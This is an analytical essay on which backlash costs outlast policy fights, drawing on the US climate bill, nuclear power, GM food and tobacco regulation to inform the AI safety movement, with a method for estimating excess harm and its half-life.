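# Which Backlash Costs Outlast a Policy Fight: Climate, Nuclear Power, GM Food, Tobacco and AI Safety

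## Four policy fights and how each ended

Campaigns for regulation often provoke organized opposition, which can damage the cause well beyond the bill or rule in dispute. Hostility to the cause may become part of a political party's identity, the campaign's vocabulary may become a liability, officials may stop listening to its advocates, and donors may move their money elsewhere. It is unclear which of these harms outlast the fight, and for how long. Much of the evidence comes from four policy fights: the attempt to cap US greenhouse gas emissions in 2009 and 2010, the long dispute over nuclear power, the conflict over genetically modified (GM) food, and the campaign to regulate tobacco in the United States.

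The question now matters to the AI safety movement, which consists of researchers, advocacy groups and donors who want rules or practices that would prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. Their proposals range from safety tests before a company releases a model to a halt in the development of more powerful ones. In 2023, groups such as PauseAI began holding public protests to call for a halt. The movement is asking governments to restrain a rich industry before the worst of the harm it fears has happened. If a push fails, the movement might lose only that bill, or it might be weaker for years.

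Advocates of restriction lost the climate fight. They won much of what they wanted on nuclear power and on GM crops in Europe, although governments have recently undone part of it. They lost on tobacco in Congress in 1998 but won there in 2009. Most of the public hostility in the nuclear and GM fights was directed at the technology and its makers, so we can learn more from those two cases about how long distrust of an industry lasts than about how a defeated movement recovers.

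### The US climate bill, 2009–2010

The climate campaign asked Congress for cap-and-trade, in which the government sets a legal limit on total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies buy and sell them. Supporters liked it partly because a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, had pushed through a cap-and-trade scheme in 1990 for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. That scheme cut the pollution at a fraction of the predicted cost. But the Senate voted down caps on carbon in 2003 and 2005, and a third bill stalled in 2008. Environmental groups also remembered 1993, when the House voted 219–213 for a budget bill that included an energy tax. The journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013) recount in *The Too Polite Revolution* that the tax was partly blamed when 27 of the Democrats who had backed it lost their seats a year later.

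This time the environmental groups decided to involve industry from the start. The US Climate Action Partnership, or USCAP, grew out of conversations that began in 2004 between the heads of General Electric, the Environmental Defense Fund and the World Resources Institute, and went public in 2007. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members: five large environmental groups, and companies that included some of the country's biggest polluters, such as Duke Energy, BP, Shell, ConocoPhillips and Dow Chemical. The environmental groups hoped that corporate backing would sway legislators from coal states. The companies believed that regulation was coming and wanted to help write it, and they preferred one federal market to rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or from fifty states. USCAP published its blueprint on 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama took office.

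Two House Democrats, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, wrote the bill. It would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050. To win votes, its sponsors agreed to give away 85 percent of the permits, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed it as too weak. It became the first comprehensive carbon cap to pass either chamber when the House approved it on 26 June 2009 by 219–212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against.

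Republican leaders attacked the vote the same day, and their campaign committee began advertising against swing-district Democrats who had supported it. The oil and gas industry spent a record $175 million on lobbying that year. During the summer recess, Tea Party protesters crowded into congress members' public meetings in their districts and denounced those who had voted for the bill as "cap and traitors". The Tea Party, a conservative movement, had started in February 2009 after a television commentator railed against a government plan to help struggling mortgage holders. The political scientist Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, put the number of its local groups at about 900 and also described its national organizations with wealthy backers, such as Americans for Prosperity, which the billionaire Koch brothers funded. The movement was already four months old when the House voted,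 and it fought health reform just as hard, so the climate bill cannot account for all the anger that met it.

In the Senate, the bill's supporters needed sixty votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans boycotted the committee vote on a first version in November 2009. The Democrat John Kerry, the independent Joe Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham then tried to negotiate a deal that combined a cap with more nuclear power and offshore drilling, until Graham pulled out. John McCain, a Republican who had co-sponsored the earlier carbon bills, had already left the effort, facing a hard primary. The Tea Party was strongest in primaries, and in Delaware its candidate beat Mike Castle, a Republican congressman who had supported cap-and-trade. Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, gave up in July 2010. Eos (2019), the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, dates the bill's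 failure to 22 July. Republicans won the House that November, and the new majority tried to strip the EPA of its power over greenhouse gases. Neither chamber has passed an economy-wide cap since.

Skocpol rejects two explanations that many environmentalists gave, the recession and Obama's decision to put health reform first. Health reform passed in the same slump under the same president, and its supporters had complained about his passivity in almost the same words. She does grant one large difference: Democrats could pass health reform on their own, but Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose a carbon cap, so the climate bill could not survive a unanimous Republican refusal. Bartosiewicz and Miley put more weight on the campaign's own mistakes. Its leaders did not foresee how fierce the reaction to the House vote would be, and they started on the Senate too late.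 The two accounts agree on the consequences. Bartosiewicz and Miley judged the movement further from a carbon cap in early 2013 than before Obama's election, and Skocpol concluded that the attempt had helped its opponents organize for later battles.

### Nuclear power

In the United States, the dispute over nuclear power began plant by plant rather than over a single bill. Local residents and environmentalists objected to particular reactors in licensing hearings, in court and then on the sites. In the spring of 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the construction site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. A year earlier, California had barred new plants by law until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The utilities, the reactor manufacturers and, for most of the period, the federal government supported nuclear power.

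On 28 March 1979, the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident gave the protesters a national audience, and close to 200,000 people attended a rally in New York that September. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974 and placed no new orders between 1979 and the late 2000s.

The protesters deserve only part of the credit for that. Orders had collapsed before the accident because electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, and interest rates and construction costs were rising. The industry kept operating, with about a hundred reactors supplying roughly a fifth of the country's electricity, and one of the two units at Seabrook opened in 1990. The movement's clearest local victory was at Shoreham, on Long Island, where the utility had to abandon a finished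 plant after county and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

In Europe, opponents of nuclear power won national decisions. Austrians voted in 1978 against switching on a completed reactor. After a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy shut its last reactor in 1990. Germany legislated a phase-out in 2002 and Belgium in 2003. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the German plants in 2010, then reversed itself within months, after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Swiss voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017.

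Much of this has since been reversed. Belgium's parliament scrapped its phase-out law on 15 May 2025, and the lower house of Italy's parliament passed an enabling law for new reactors on 4 June 2026, according to *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026). Switzerland has also lifted its ban, Power Technology reported in August (*Switzerland faces critical energy crossroads*, 2026). Fifteen of the EU's 27 member states now belong to an alliance that France started in 2023 to promote nuclear power, according to The Brussels Times (*Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance*, 2026). Belgium moved from observer to full member in February 2025. Heatmap News reported in early December that pro-nuclear parties were set to lead in Spain and that Germany remained the big question (*Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete*, 2026).

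Governments lifting restrictions on nuclear power say they want low-carbon power at all hours and less dependence on imported energy, reasons that have little to do with the old quarrel over accidents. Large technology companies want electricity for data centres. Microsoft has signed a twenty-year contract for the output of Three Mile Island's other reactor, Unit 1, which its owner shut in 2019 for financial reasons and plans to restart in late 2027. A change in the law does not guarantee a working reactor, and Couture and van de Wiel point out that earlier surges of enthusiasm for nuclear power came to little. But the legal restrictions that the anti-nuclear movement won have proved reversible, in Belgium's case after 22 years. Public distrust has followed a separate course from the law.

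### Genetically modified food

European governments paid little attention to GM crops until 1996, when the first shipments of American GM soya arrived. British ministers had acknowledged that year that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, and consumers distrusted official assurances about food. Environmental groups, consumer organizations and many farmers campaigned against GM crops, while the US government and biotechnology companies such as Monsanto defended them. Several countries banned crops that the EU had approved, and between early 1998 and the spring of 1999 the big supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

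In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) announced that they would block further approvals of GM crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Their opposition was enough to halt approvals. The EU passed no law declaring a moratorium, but it approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged this at the World Trade Organization and won a ruling in 2006. The ruling changed little on European farms. The EU had by then adopted the stricter rules, and in 2015 it let member states ban cultivation on their own territory, which more than half did. By 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

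American campaigners had a smaller goal, mandatory labelling. They lost a ballot measure in California in 2012 by about three percentage points, after food and seed companies heavily outspent them. They lost again in Washington State in 2013 and in Colorado and Oregon in 2014, with a margin in Oregon of 837 votes out of some 1.5 million. Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014, and from that year the food industry backed bills in Congress to override state labels. The House passed one in July 2015, but a Senate version failed a procedural vote in March 2016. Vermont's law took effect in July 2016. Later that month Obama signed a federal law that replaced state labels with a mandatory national disclosure rule. Companies could comply with a scannable code instead of words on the packet, and the official term became "bioengineered". Many campaigners thought disclosure in this form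 was worthless.

In Europe the argument has moved to gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that crops made with the newer techniques fall under the GMO rules of 2001. The European Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the old rules govern these plants until it begins to apply on 17 July 2028.

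The new regime creates two categories of plants. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* explains that plants in the first category, which the EU treats as equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones, are fully exempt from GMO law after a verification procedure. Plants in the second stay under the existing GMO rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Crops that carry genes from unrelated species, the original target of the protests, gain nothing from the reform. Opponents are still fighting the regulation, and Slovakia and a German association of organic plant breeders have each sued to challenge it, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, a notice from GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food.

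### Tobacco

Mississippi sued American cigarette makers in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. On 20 June 1997 the companies and a group of state attorneys general announced a proposed settlement. The industry would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept FDA regulation and give up much of its advertising. In return it would get protection from class actions and from punitive damages for its past conduct. Only Congress could grant that protection, so the deal needed a federal law.

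John McCain, who would later co-sponsor the carbon bills, took charge of it in the Senate. His version was much tougher on the companies and would have raised the payments to about $516 billion and added $1.10 to the price of a pack. The Commerce Committee approved it 19–1 on 1 April 1998. A week later the companies abandoned the talks. They spent about $40 million on advertisements that presented the bill as a tax on working people and an expansion of government. Public health campaigners had split over whether to offer the industry any legal protection. On 17 June supporters won 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and the bill died.

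The states went ahead without Congress. On 23 November 1998 the four largest tobacco manufacturers signed an agreement with 46 states; the other four had already settled separately. The companies promised about $206 billion over 25 years and gave up billboards, cartoon characters and most sponsorship. The agreement left out FDA regulation, which campaigners had come close to winning the year before, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the agency lacked the authority it had claimed in 1996.

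Campaigners spent most of the following decade trying to get that authority from Congress. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported them, having decided it could accept federal regulation. Its main rivals remained opposed and complained that marketing restrictions would preserve its lead. The Senate passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act 79–17. The law lets the FDA regulate the contents and marketing of cigarettes and lower their nicotine, but forbids it to reduce nicotine to zero or ban cigarettes outright. Obama signed it on 22 June 2009, four days before the House voted on the climate bill.

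## What counts as a lasting backlash cost

A backlash cost is a harm to the movement itself that goes beyond losing a particular bill, rule or treaty and leaves the movement less able to act in later fights. The harm must result from the triggering fight, meaning the dispute over the bill, rule or treaty that set off the backlash. When the Senate abandoned the climate bill in July 2010, for example, the bill's supporters lost a law they had come close to winning. That loss alone is not a backlash cost, because any movement that loses a vote suffers the same kind of loss.

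These conditions exclude much that people loosely call backlash. The death of the tobacco bill in 1998 was an ordinary defeat. A grant that ends because the donor meant to fund only one campaign does not count, but the loss of a donor who concludes from the defeat that the whole field is hopeless does. Opposition that predated the fight is also excluded. Democrats from coal states would have resisted a carbon cap in any year, and the oil industry had lobbyists long before 2009. Only what the fight added counts, such as a new opposing organization or a legislator who was once open to a cap and no longer is. Public distrust of a technology does not count because it hurts the companies that make the technology, as fear of reactors hurt the utilities and helped anti-nuclear protesters.

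### Theories of backlash

Political scientists disagree about how broadly to define backlash. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, Patashnik (2022) uses the word for any widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change, and lists the cap-and-trade fight as an example. To measure how common such resistance had become, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned backlash over domestic policy. The two years with the most articles were 1964 and 1966, and the next three were 2016, 2017 and 2019. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, and by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade and immigration. Patashnik acknowledges that counting a newspaper's use of a word is a rough measure.

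Patashnik (2023) argues in *Countermobilization* that policies themselves provoke backlash, for instance by imposing losses or overreaching. To mount a backlash, people who stand to lose also need the resources to organize and somewhere to take their complaint. The American political system offers many such places. A new majority there can also undo much of what the last one did, so those who lose a policy fight have reason to prepare for the next one.

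SoRelle (2025), reviewing *Countermobilization*, objects that such a broad definition includes ordinary politics. Interest groups always mobilize against policies that would cost them money, and it is unclear what calling that backlash adds. SoRelle suggests reserving the term for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Theorizing Backlash Politics*, also prefer a narrower definition, in which backlash politics must aim to restore an earlier state of affairs, have extraordinary goals or use extraordinary tactics, and have entered mainstream public debate. Most opponents of the 2009 climate bill would not qualify, because they were defending existing law. The House majority that later tried to strip the EPA of its existing powers comes closer. Zürn and Alter describe three ways such politics can end: it fades, it creates a new political division, or it succeeds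 in restoring the earlier state of affairs.

SoRelle's objection matters if the aim is to explain why people mobilize. It matters less for measuring the damage, because a company protecting its profits can end a movement's access to an official as effectively as an angry crowd can. The measurement depends more on whether the company would have done so anyway.

### Public anger and organized opponents

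Some apparent public backlash comes from people who opposed the cause all along. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) looked for opinion backlash against gay rights, which they defined strictly as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion after an event that threatens the status quo. They randomly assigned people to read an invented news story about a court extending gay rights in Oregon, the legislature doing so, or a pride parade, while a control group read about gun control. They then asked how warmly people felt toward gay men and lesbians and whether they supported same-sex marriage. They also questioned a fresh sample in the days after two favourable Supreme Court decisions in June 2013. They found no backlash in either test, even among groups predisposed to dislike gay people.

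*Elite Mobilization* (2019), a later article by the same researchers, examines a case that journalists had treated as a classic backlash. Iowa's Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in April 2009, and in November 2010 voters removed three of its justices, the first to lose a retention vote since Iowa began holding them 48 years earlier. But just six contributions, totalling $990,851, funded the campaign against the justices, and only about 18 percent of the money came from inside the state. By comparison, the Democrat who lost that year's Senate race in Iowa by nearly 31 points had 1,623 donors. The justices' names were on the back of the ballot, which many voters usually leave blank. Far fewer left it blank in 2010 than in 2002, and the change was concentrated in counties with many evangelical Christians, whom the campaign had told to turn the ballot over. Meanwhile, support for same-sex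 marriage in Iowa rose from about 27 percent around the time of the ruling to about 36 percent in March 2011.

This is good evidence that a push for rights need not make the average citizen hostile, but it is weaker evidence about party division. The experiments measured reactions to a single news story, whereas voters in a long fight may spend months hearing their own party's leaders attack a proposal. *Elite Mobilization* cites research in which attitudes toward transgender people changed as party elites polarized on the issue. Elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other prominent figures about where a voter's party stands, can therefore change opinion that would not have moved by itself. Patashnik finds that backlashes are "rarely wholly organic or completely contrived". That fits both Iowa and the climate fight, which involved local Tea Party groups and wealthy national backers.

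The Iowa justices lost their seats regardless of who started the campaign against them. A movement can likewise suffer a backlash cost while public opinion moves in its favour, if a few donors build an opposing organization or frighten officials. A count based on opinion polls would leave out that cost.

### Excess harm and half-life

To tell whether a harm has lasted, we have to compare the movement's position with the one it would have held had the fight never happened. The difference is the excess harm. On any measure where a higher number is worse for the movement,

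excess harm at time *t* = observed position at *t* − position expected at *t* without the fight.

In an invented example, pollsters ask the same question every year, and the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans, has been growing by 2 points a year. The gap is 20 points in year 0. In year 1 the parties fight over a bill and the gap jumps to 30. It would have reached 22 anyway, so the excess harm is 8 points. The table gives two versions of what follows. In the first, the gap goes back to growing by 2 points a year, and in the second it grows more slowly than that for a while.

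| Year | Gap expected without the fight | Gap if the harm persists | Excess harm | Gap if the harm fades | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 30 | 8 | 30 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 38 | 8 | 34 | 4 |
| 9 | 38 | 46 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| 13 | 46 | 54 | 8 | 47 | 1 |

If the harm persists, the gap in year 13 is 34 points wider than before the fight, and blaming the fight for all 34 would overstate its effect more than fourfold. If the harm fades, the gap still widens in every survey, by 27 points in all, but the fight accounts for only one of those points by the end. The original 8 points can also be seen as four years of ordinary growth that arrived early. If the gap would have levelled off at some ceiling even without the fight, the expected gap eventually catches up with the actual one, and the excess harm falls to zero without the movement regaining any ground.

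The half-life is the time an excess harm takes to shrink by half, four years in the fading version. Two readings are enough for an estimate:

half-life = years between readings × ln 2 ÷ ln(earlier excess ÷ later excess).

If the excess is 8 points in year 1 and 5 points in year 4, its half-life is 3 × 0.693 ÷ 0.470, or about 4.4 years. Survey error can change this estimate greatly. If the year 4 figure could be off by 3 points either way, the true excess might be 2 points, for a half-life of 1.5 years, or 8 points, which would mean it hasn't faded at all. With more readings, an analyst can fit a straight line to the logarithm of the excess over time and calculate the half-life from its slope.

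Public health researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a new policy changed a disease rate that was already rising or falling. Their usual tool is interrupted time series regression. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* gives the model as

E(*Y*ₜ) = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*X*ₜ + β₃(*t* − *t*\*)*X*ₜ,

where *t*\* is the date of the intervention and *X*ₜ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is the jump and β₃ is the change in slope. Setting *X*ₜ to zero gives the expected line, so the excess harm is β₂ + β₃(*t* − *t*\*). In the version where the harm persists, β₁ is 2, β₂ is 8 and β₃ is 0. If β₃ were positive, the harm would be growing and would have no half-life. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, call it essential to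 propose the form of the effect in advance and note that researchers often omit this step. Someone who chooses between a jump and a change of slope after seeing the data can usually find one that suits the argument.

The expected line is the weak point. If the old trend in the example had been 2.5 points a year, the expected gap in year 13 would be 52.5, and the fading version would show the fight narrowing the gap by 5.5 points. The starting date matters too. *Political instability and child anemia in Peru* puts anaemia in 2024 at 1.4 percentage points below the expected level if the break came in 2017, and 1.4 points above it if the break came in 2018. Policy fights rarely have a clear starting date. The climate fight, for example, could be dated from the USCAP blueprint in January 2009 or the House vote that June.

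Using a single half-life also means assuming that the harm shrinks by the same proportion each year. Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson (2000), in *Fractional integration methods in political science*, explain that some series recover from a shock this way, while others never return to their old level. Other series return very slowly, so that the second halving takes longer than the first. Public opinion may well follow this slow pattern because it mixes people who react differently. Uncommitted voters may soon forget a quarrel that committed partisans remember. Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson tested quarterly figures on approval of Congress from 1974 to 1993. They could reject the fast, constant-rate pattern, but even with two decades of data they could not tell slow recovery from no recovery. Few policy fights have left records that good, and for lost access or a tainted word there may be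 no regular series. Often we can at best estimate whether a cost lasts for months, years or decades.

### Why some harms last

A harm lasts if its own effects help to renew it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, two of the three balls are now red, and another red draw is more likely. By the time the urn holds hundreds of balls, a single draw hardly changes the proportions. Early accidents therefore have large and lasting effects, and late efforts to reverse them achieve little.

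Pierson sees similar processes in political organizations. Founding a group takes a lot of money and work, but an established group can often support itself. Of 40 very large American associations founded before 1900, 19 kept a membership above roughly 1 percent of the population for at least five decades. Those groups were unusually successful, so a typical lobbying group is probably less durable. But an organization built to defeat one bill still has staff to pay and a list of supporters after the bill is dead, which gives it good reason to look for another threat. Evangelical leaders found in the 1970s that opposing gay rights helped them raise money, according to *Elite Mobilization*, and some of the groups that fought same-sex marriage in 1996 also worked on later campaigns.

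Pierson also stresses that people in politics act on what they expect others to do, because backing the losing side hurts them. Party primaries can make a harm last in this way. After Mike Castle lost in Delaware, other Republicans who favoured a carbon cap had reason to keep quiet. Voters then heard only one position from the party, which made the next dissenter easier to attack. A signed pledge adds to the pressure by giving a challenger written proof of any change of mind. New candidates may sign because the incumbents have, so the commitment can last after the politicians who first made it have left office.

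The harms that last longest are those that opponents write into law. Patashnik describes how white supremacists reacted to Black political gains after the American Civil War with violence and then with poll taxes and literacy tests, which kept Black citizens of the former Confederacy from voting long after the original struggle. No modern regulatory fight is as cruel, but people who win power in any backlash can change the rules to make it harder for their opponents to regain power.

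Other harms depend on a chain of events, each provoking the next. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) reports the social scientist James Mahoney's distinction between these reactive sequences and self-reinforcing ones, in which a pattern reproduces itself over a long period. A reactive sequence can stop when an event fails to provoke a response. An official who resents a campaign eventually leaves office, and the successor may not share the resentment, although turnover also removes a movement's allies. Campaigners can replace a word that has become unpopular, which helps if people disliked the word more than the proposal. New events can also change what governments want, as they have with nuclear power in Europe.

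On this reasoning, hostility that has become part of a party's identity should last longest, and hostility to a particular word should fade soonest. Losses of access and money should rank between the two, depending on whether anyone has an interest in keeping the movement out.

### A bill that fails in a recession

The causal condition is hardest to apply when a bill fails during a recession and support for the cause was already falling. Suppose support had been falling by 3 points a year, then fell 12 points in the two years when Congress debated and abandoned the bill. The old trend accounts for 6 of those points. But if unemployment rose sharply in those two years, support would probably have fallen faster even without a bill, so attributing the other 6 points to the fight would overstate the harm. A country with a similar recession but no such bill offers a better comparison than the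 old trend. If support there had been falling at the same pace and then fell 10 points over the same two years, only about 2 of the 12 points can be attributed to the fight.

This method, comparative interrupted time series, compares how far each group departed from its own earlier trend. *Changes in the Place of Death of Patients With Cancer* used it to study the effects of insurance cover for home hospice care in Korea. It needs a comparison group that was unaffected by the event but subject to all the same other influences, which is hard to find when comparing countries.

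The American climate fight came close to this hard case. Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, found that concern fell as much in Europe as in the United States between April 2008 and September 2009. An American bill is unlikely to have caused the decline in Europe. Within the United States, *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011) found that a rise in a state's unemployment rate reduced Google searches for "global warming". Every state was exposed to the same national debate, so the debate alone cannot easily explain why searches fell more in some states than in others. On this evidence, most of the early fall in average concern was not a backlash cost. But the European comparison ends only three months after the House vote, so it does not show what happened once the Senate gave up.

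Average concern may also barely change when party leaders take opposite sides in a fight, even as the gap between the parties widens. A recession may lower concern in both parties and leave the gap unchanged. The partisan gap is therefore a better measure of the fight's effect, provided that the recession did not itself affect Democrats and Republicans differently.

The bill and the slump may also have worked together. If voters who feared for their jobs were quicker to believe that a carbon cap would destroy those jobs, the harm required both. It still counts as a backlash cost, because it would not have happened without the bill. But a movement that next campaigns when the economy is stronger should expect less harm.

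## Partisan identity in climate policy and tobacco control

A position becomes part of partisan identity when it marks a person as belonging to a party, so that changing it looks disloyal. Opposition to climate policy now works that way among Republican politicians, and it has outlasted the cap-and-trade bill by sixteen years. But the parties had moved far apart on the environment before 2009, so the fight over that bill can explain only part of today's divide. A major tobacco bill also failed in Congress, in 1998, but eleven years later most Republican senators voted to regulate tobacco.

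### The parties before cap-and-trade

Republicans and Democrats used to pass environmental laws together. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, recalls that nobody in the Senate and only one member of the House voted against the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. The 1990 amendments, which created the acid rain scheme, passed the House 401–25 and won 89 votes in the Senate. Mitch McConnell, who later led the Senate Republicans against Obama, voted for them. James Inhofe, who cosponsored them in the House, later became the best-known climate sceptic in Congress. In 2015 he threw a snowball on the Senate floor to mock the idea of global warming.

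Ronald Reagan wanted less regulation, yet he praised the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change without recording individual votes. Jeffrey Heninger uses such cases in *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* to argue that wanting smaller government did not by itself make Republicans hostile to environmental policy. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that mainly studies the future of AI. Voters in the two parties also differed little. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the country spent too little on the environment, according to survey data in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States*. That gap had closed by the end of the 1980s.

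Democrats and Republicans in Congress already voted differently on environmental issues in 1970, and by 2010 they were much further apart. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores legislators by how often they vote for its side. Skocpol reports that the gap between the parties' average scores was 24 points in 1970, 13.5 in 1980 and 29 in 1990. It reached 63.5 points in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010.

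The parties moved apart on climate fastest in the 1990s, when Congress and the White House fought twice over climate policy. Bill Clinton chose Al Gore, the leading climate campaigner in Congress, as his running mate in 1992, and won endorsements from environmental groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics. In 1993 the new administration proposed an energy tax that exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but taxed nuclear and hydroelectric power, which also emit very little carbon. Each exemption an industry won encouraged others to ask for one, and Congress settled for a small petrol tax. In 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. Anger at the energy tax helped them, but so did a ban on assault weapons and Newt Gingrich's national campaign.

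In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that restricted developed countries and left developing ones free. Clinton's negotiators agreed to such a treaty at Kyoto that December. Clinton signed it but never asked the Senate to ratify it. The administration ran a media campaign for the treaty while conservative think tanks campaigned against it. Researchers surveyed the public before and after these campaigns. The overall shares of Americans who expected warming and who wanted the government to act hardly changed. But strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's policy and strong Republicans had moved away from it, according to AI Impacts. The Republican shift was a backlash cost of the Kyoto fight, twelve years before the House voted on cap-and-trade. The surveys were only months apart, so they don't measure how long the shift lasted.

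Opinion then recovered for a while. In Gallup's annual poll, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 percent in March 2004 to 41 percent in March 2007. Republicans worried less than Democrats throughout, but both groups became more concerned. Opinion turned in mid-2007, before the recession and well before Obama's election. Skocpol connects this to conservative media, above all Fox News, which broadcast 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007. The political scientist Frederick Mayer read the transcripts for February 2007, when the UN's climate panel published a major report and Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won two Oscars. Fox's first story simply described the report. Later that evening the channel began to feature critics who called the science political, and it continued to do so. Sceptical answers to pollsters rose sharply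 over the next year or so, mostly among Republicans.

The opponents behind this turn were reacting to a successful publicity campaign more than to a bill. The broadcasts attacked Gore and the UN panel, and Skocpol describes opponents who feared that the film would create a public consensus. The turn can look like part of the backlash to cap-and-trade if one dates the climate fight from January 2007, when USCAP went public.

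### Republican politicians after the House vote

Voting scores are a poor measure of what the 2009–10 fight added because they had little room left to change. By the mid-2000s, Republican legislators were already voting against the environmental side close to 90 percent of the time. If the gap between the parties had kept growing as it did in the 1990s, it would have reached 98 points in 2010, 24.5 points above its actual level. Under the excess-harm formula, that difference would mean the fight brought the parties together. The fight's effect is easier to see in the few Republicans who still dissented.

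Eight House Republicans voted for the climate bill in June 2009. Only one of them, Mike Castle, lost a primary in 2010. Another, Mark Kirk of Illinois, won his party's nomination for the Senate after promising to vote against the bill if it came up there. Robert Inglis of South Carolina, who had opposed cap-and-trade but favoured a carbon tax, lost his primary by more than two to one. Skocpol also names Senator Bob Bennett of Utah, a long-serving conservative, among those the Tea Party displaced. But conservatives also attacked Inglis and Bennett for voting for the unpopular bank rescue of 2008, so their defeats are weaker evidence about climate policy than they may appear.

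Other Republicans drew a lesson from the vote, whatever the voters' reasons. That autumn, 19 of the party's 20 serious challengers for Senate seats said that climate science was inconclusive or wrong. Many candidates also signed a pledge from Americans for Prosperity to oppose any climate legislation that would bring a net increase in government revenue. The group had introduced the pledge in 2008, before the bill, but the fight over the bill gave candidates a reason to sign. The pledge also covered carbon taxes, and it still bound signatories after cap-and-trade had failed. Some signatories joined the House committees that handle energy and the environment.

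Fred Upton's case is more telling than a primary defeat, because the same politician changed his position while representing the same district. Upton, a Michigan Republican, had voted to strengthen the Clean Air Act and cosponsored a bill to phase out incandescent light bulbs. *Tea Party Era GOP's Red Fred No Longer Green* (Banerjee, 2011) quotes his website as calling climate change "a serious problem that necessitates serious solutions". In 2010 Upton won an unusually close primary against a Tea Party candidate and then sought the chairmanship of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The broadcasters Glenn Beck and Rush Limbaugh attacked him as insufficiently conservative, according to Canary Media. That December, in a *Wall Street Journal* article written with the president of Americans for Prosperity, Upton said he was not convinced that carbon emissions needed regulating. The article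 called the EPA's plans "an unconstitutional power grab", in a passage reproduced in *Why Is Fred Upton Lending His Name To The Koch Brothers' War*, by the environmental group NRDC. Upton got the chairmanship and led the House effort to strip the EPA of its power over greenhouse gases.

Party leaders and conservative groups could use the same pressure against any member who wanted a nomination or a committee post. The pressure also outlasted the bill. The 2012 Republican platform opposed all cap-and-trade legislation, four years after the party's presidential nominee had campaigned for a version of it. In June 2016 the House voted on a resolution condemning carbon taxes, and no Republican voted against it. Losing Republican allies made lobbying for climate policy harder and meant that Republican voters seldom heard their own politicians defend it.

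### Who turned Republicans against climate policy

Skocpol blames conservative organizations. Of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that disputed environmental problems, 130 were sponsored by a conservative think tank or written by an author with ties to one. The think tanks' output rose steeply in the 1990s, when Republican legislators moved to the right well ahead of their voters. Fox and talk radio later brought the arguments to those voters, and the Tea Party punished politicians who refused to accept them.

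Skocpol cites the sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, who combined repeated poll questions into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010. Votes and statements by party politicians had the largest effect on the index. The economy and war casualties had modest effects, and severe weather and news about science had no significant effect. The index does not separate Republicans from Democrats, so it cannot show directly what widened the gap between them. The researchers also found no separate effect of media coverage, although they thought politicians' statements reached the public through it. The evidence that Fox widened the gap is therefore mainly the timing, and because the channel's audience was conservative to begin with, its producers may have followed their viewers' opinions as well as shaped them.

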